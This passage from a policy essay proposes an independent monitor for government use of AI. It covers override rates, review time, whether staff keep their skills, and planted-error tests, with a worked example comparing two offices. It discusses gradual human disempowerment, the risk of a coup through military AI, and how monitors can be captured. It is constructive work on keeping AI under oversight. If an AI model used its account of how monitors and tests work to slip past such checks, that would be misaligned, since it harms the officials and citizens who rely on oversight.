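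The question is harder for the United States, because a new body would share GAO's weak points, which are its access to records and the choice of its next head. If Congress put the monitor in the executive branch, the president might be able to dismiss its leaders. If Congress kept the monitor under its own control, the monitor could observe but could not give orders. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give the head of GAO power to carry out the laws, because Congress can remove him. Strengthening GAO therefore looks like the better choice, provided Congress also repairs GAO's access to records.

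### What a monitor would measure

The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as AI's role in the security forces, cover a whole state, but an inspector visiting a benefits office needs something she can count there. Four measures would cover most of what matters.

| Measure | How to collect it | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's recommendations that officials overturn | Log the recommendation and the final decision | The share falls towards zero | An accurate tool also needs few corrections |
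| Minutes of review per decision | Times at which an official opens and closes a file | Less time than it takes to read the file | Officials can leave files open |
| Whether staff could do the work unaided | Staff decide a random batch of cases without seeing the AI's answer | More errors, or many more hours per case, than a year before | The agency may put its best people on the test |
| Whether a citizen can reach a person who can change the result | Test callers with realistic problems | Callers reach only people who read out the software's answer | Staff may recognise the test callers |

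The measures detect different failures. An official may spend 20 minutes on a file and still lack the authority to change it. The test callers would show whether anyone has that authority. The British committee similarly said that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the result (Legal Cheek, *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights*, 2026).

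The third measure matters most for gradual disempowerment, and a monitor could get early warning of a decline. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think a task will be automated, before the software can do it, so recruitment and training would fall first. The drop in new claims examiners at Veterans Affairs could be such a warning, though a hiring freeze would produce the same drop. Customer satisfaction would be a poor guide, because service could improve while people's influence shrank.

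A monitor can't measure every tool at once, and the best ones to start with are those used for routine tasks with high stakes. Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts public tasks by how much they vary and how badly an error could damage someone's rights. He considers routine tasks with low stakes the safest for AI, and varied tasks with high stakes the worst, because AI will make frequent mistakes on them. He finds routine tasks with high stakes the hardest to judge. Reviewers stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, and are then unprepared for the case it gets wrong. A House of Lords committee that studied technology in the justice system found "significant and worrying" evidence of users failing to engage meaningfully with automated output, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI in justice system*.

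Forethought's principle that government AI should serve no partisan interest calls for a different kind of check. A monitor could read the instructions that an agency gives its model. It could also submit pairs of grant applications that differ only in politically loaded words and count how often the result changes. Forethought also recommends that the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A monitor would need security clearance to check these, so the job probably belongs with the committees that already oversee defence and intelligence.

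### Telling an accurate tool from careless reviewers

Suppose an office uses AI to recommend decisions on 10,000 claims, and officials overturn 200 of them. That 2 per cent override rate could mean that the tool is right 98 per cent of the time and the reviewers correct the rest, or that the tool makes many mistakes and the reviewers miss most of them.

The monitor can test whether officials notice an AI system's mistakes by planting errors. It prepares 100 files with recommendations it knows are wrong, mixes them with the ordinary work and counts how many the officials catch. Airport security tests baggage screeners the same way, by adding fake images of weapons to scans.

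| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Real claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recommendations that officials overturned | 200 | 200 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 95 | 20 |
| Estimated real errors by the tool | about 210 | about 1,000 |
| Estimated errors that reached claimants | about 10 | about 800 |

The estimate divides the number of overturned recommendations by the share of planted errors caught. In office B that share was a fifth, so the 200 corrections imply that the tool made about 1,000 mistakes. With only 100 planted files, the true number could by chance be anywhere from roughly 700 to 1,500, but that range is far from office A's.

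The calculation is valid only if officials were right each time they overturned the tool's recommendation, and if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The monitor should therefore also plant files with correct recommendations, to catch officials who overturn them at random. It should choose the errors itself, because an agency might plant only obvious ones. The best source is old files in which an appeal later exposed a mistake. Each file needs an invented claimant, or a block on any payment, so that no real person suffers if an official misses the error.

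The test takes little staff time, since 100 planted cases at 15 minutes each add up to 25 hours. Officials may resent it as a trap. It would work better if agencies used the results to change workloads before they disciplined anyone, because an official who has three minutes a file may be missing errors for lack of time.

### Objections to a monitor

A new body could duplicate the work of others. Britain's 13 regulators already overlap, and Ludlam and colleagues warn that a central regulator might impose the same rules on hospitals and law firms without understanding either. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes that a central body should convene the existing regulators, fill gaps between them and sort out overlaps. These objections apply less to a monitor than to a regulator, because a monitor wouldn't have to write medical rules, and the minutes spent on a review mean much the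 same in a tax office and a hospital. But they are another reason to give the task to an auditor that already works in every department.

Agencies would face serious delays if the body had to approve tools in advance. If one reviewer spent three weeks on each of the 445 high-impact uses in the United States, the work would take about 29 people a year. But suppliers update their models often. If every tool needed a new approval four times a year, the body would need about 116 people, and agencies would spend much of the year waiting. Measuring tools already in use doesn't cause these delays. Advance approval makes sense for the few uses in which a mistake is hard to reverse, such as detaining someone or removing a child from their family.

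A monitor could also come to share the outlook of the agencies or the suppliers, especially if its staff hope to work for them later. Rules on moving between these jobs help a little. Publishing the figures for each tool helps more, because if a monitor was lenient with one agency, academics and rival suppliers could compare that agency's figures with those of others. Funding could also be used to put pressure on the monitor. A law could fix its budget at 1 per cent of the government's spending on AI contracts, which would be £33.5 million on Britain's reported total. The budget would then grow with the monitor's workload, but the monitor would also gain from every new contract.

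An independent monitor would be unelected, which is a strong objection to letting it stop government programmes, even if it is accountable to Parliament. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites a YouGov survey in which 87 per cent of people backed a law requiring developers to prove that AI is safe before release, but support for a rule about companies isn't a mandate to overrule ministers. The objection is much weaker against a monitor that only measures how the government uses AI, since a minister could still automate a department and the public could see the result. Forethought offers politicians a reason to accept this kind of monitor. Nobody knows who will hold power next, so even powerful leaders have an interest in limits that would bind their successors.

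A monitor without power may be ignored. After five months, the Treasury bureau still hadn't carried out any of GAO's recommendations on DOGE's access. Legislators could write the consequences of a poor test result into law in advance. For example, if officials caught fewer than half of the planted errors in a tool, the agency could no longer claim that their judgement was the principal basis for its decisions, and the high-impact safeguards would apply automatically. Elected politicians would set the threshold and the monitor would measure the result, so neither would have to persuade the agency each time. A US court might object if a figure from GAO directly bound an agency, but Congress could have an inspector general or an outside contractor run the test instead.

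Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can oversee AI that works at great speed and scale, so a monitor would probably need AI itself. If it bought a model from the company whose product it was testing, the model and the product might share blind spots, and the supplier would have an interest in the outcome. The planted-error test avoids most of these problems, because people can prepare the files and count the results. For larger jobs, such as reading a million logs, the monitor could use models from several companies and have staff check a sample by hand. Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposals for contracts would help, because he wants the state to keep its own data and logs and to develop open-source alternatives, which a monitor could run without a supplier's permission.

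Someone would also have to check the monitor. A legislative committee can question its head and commission reviews, but its members can't easily tell a good technical audit from a bad one. The committee could ask another country's audit office to build faults into a few test systems and count how many the monitor found. The monitor would also publish its methods and figures, so a university could repeat the work at an agency willing to give it access.
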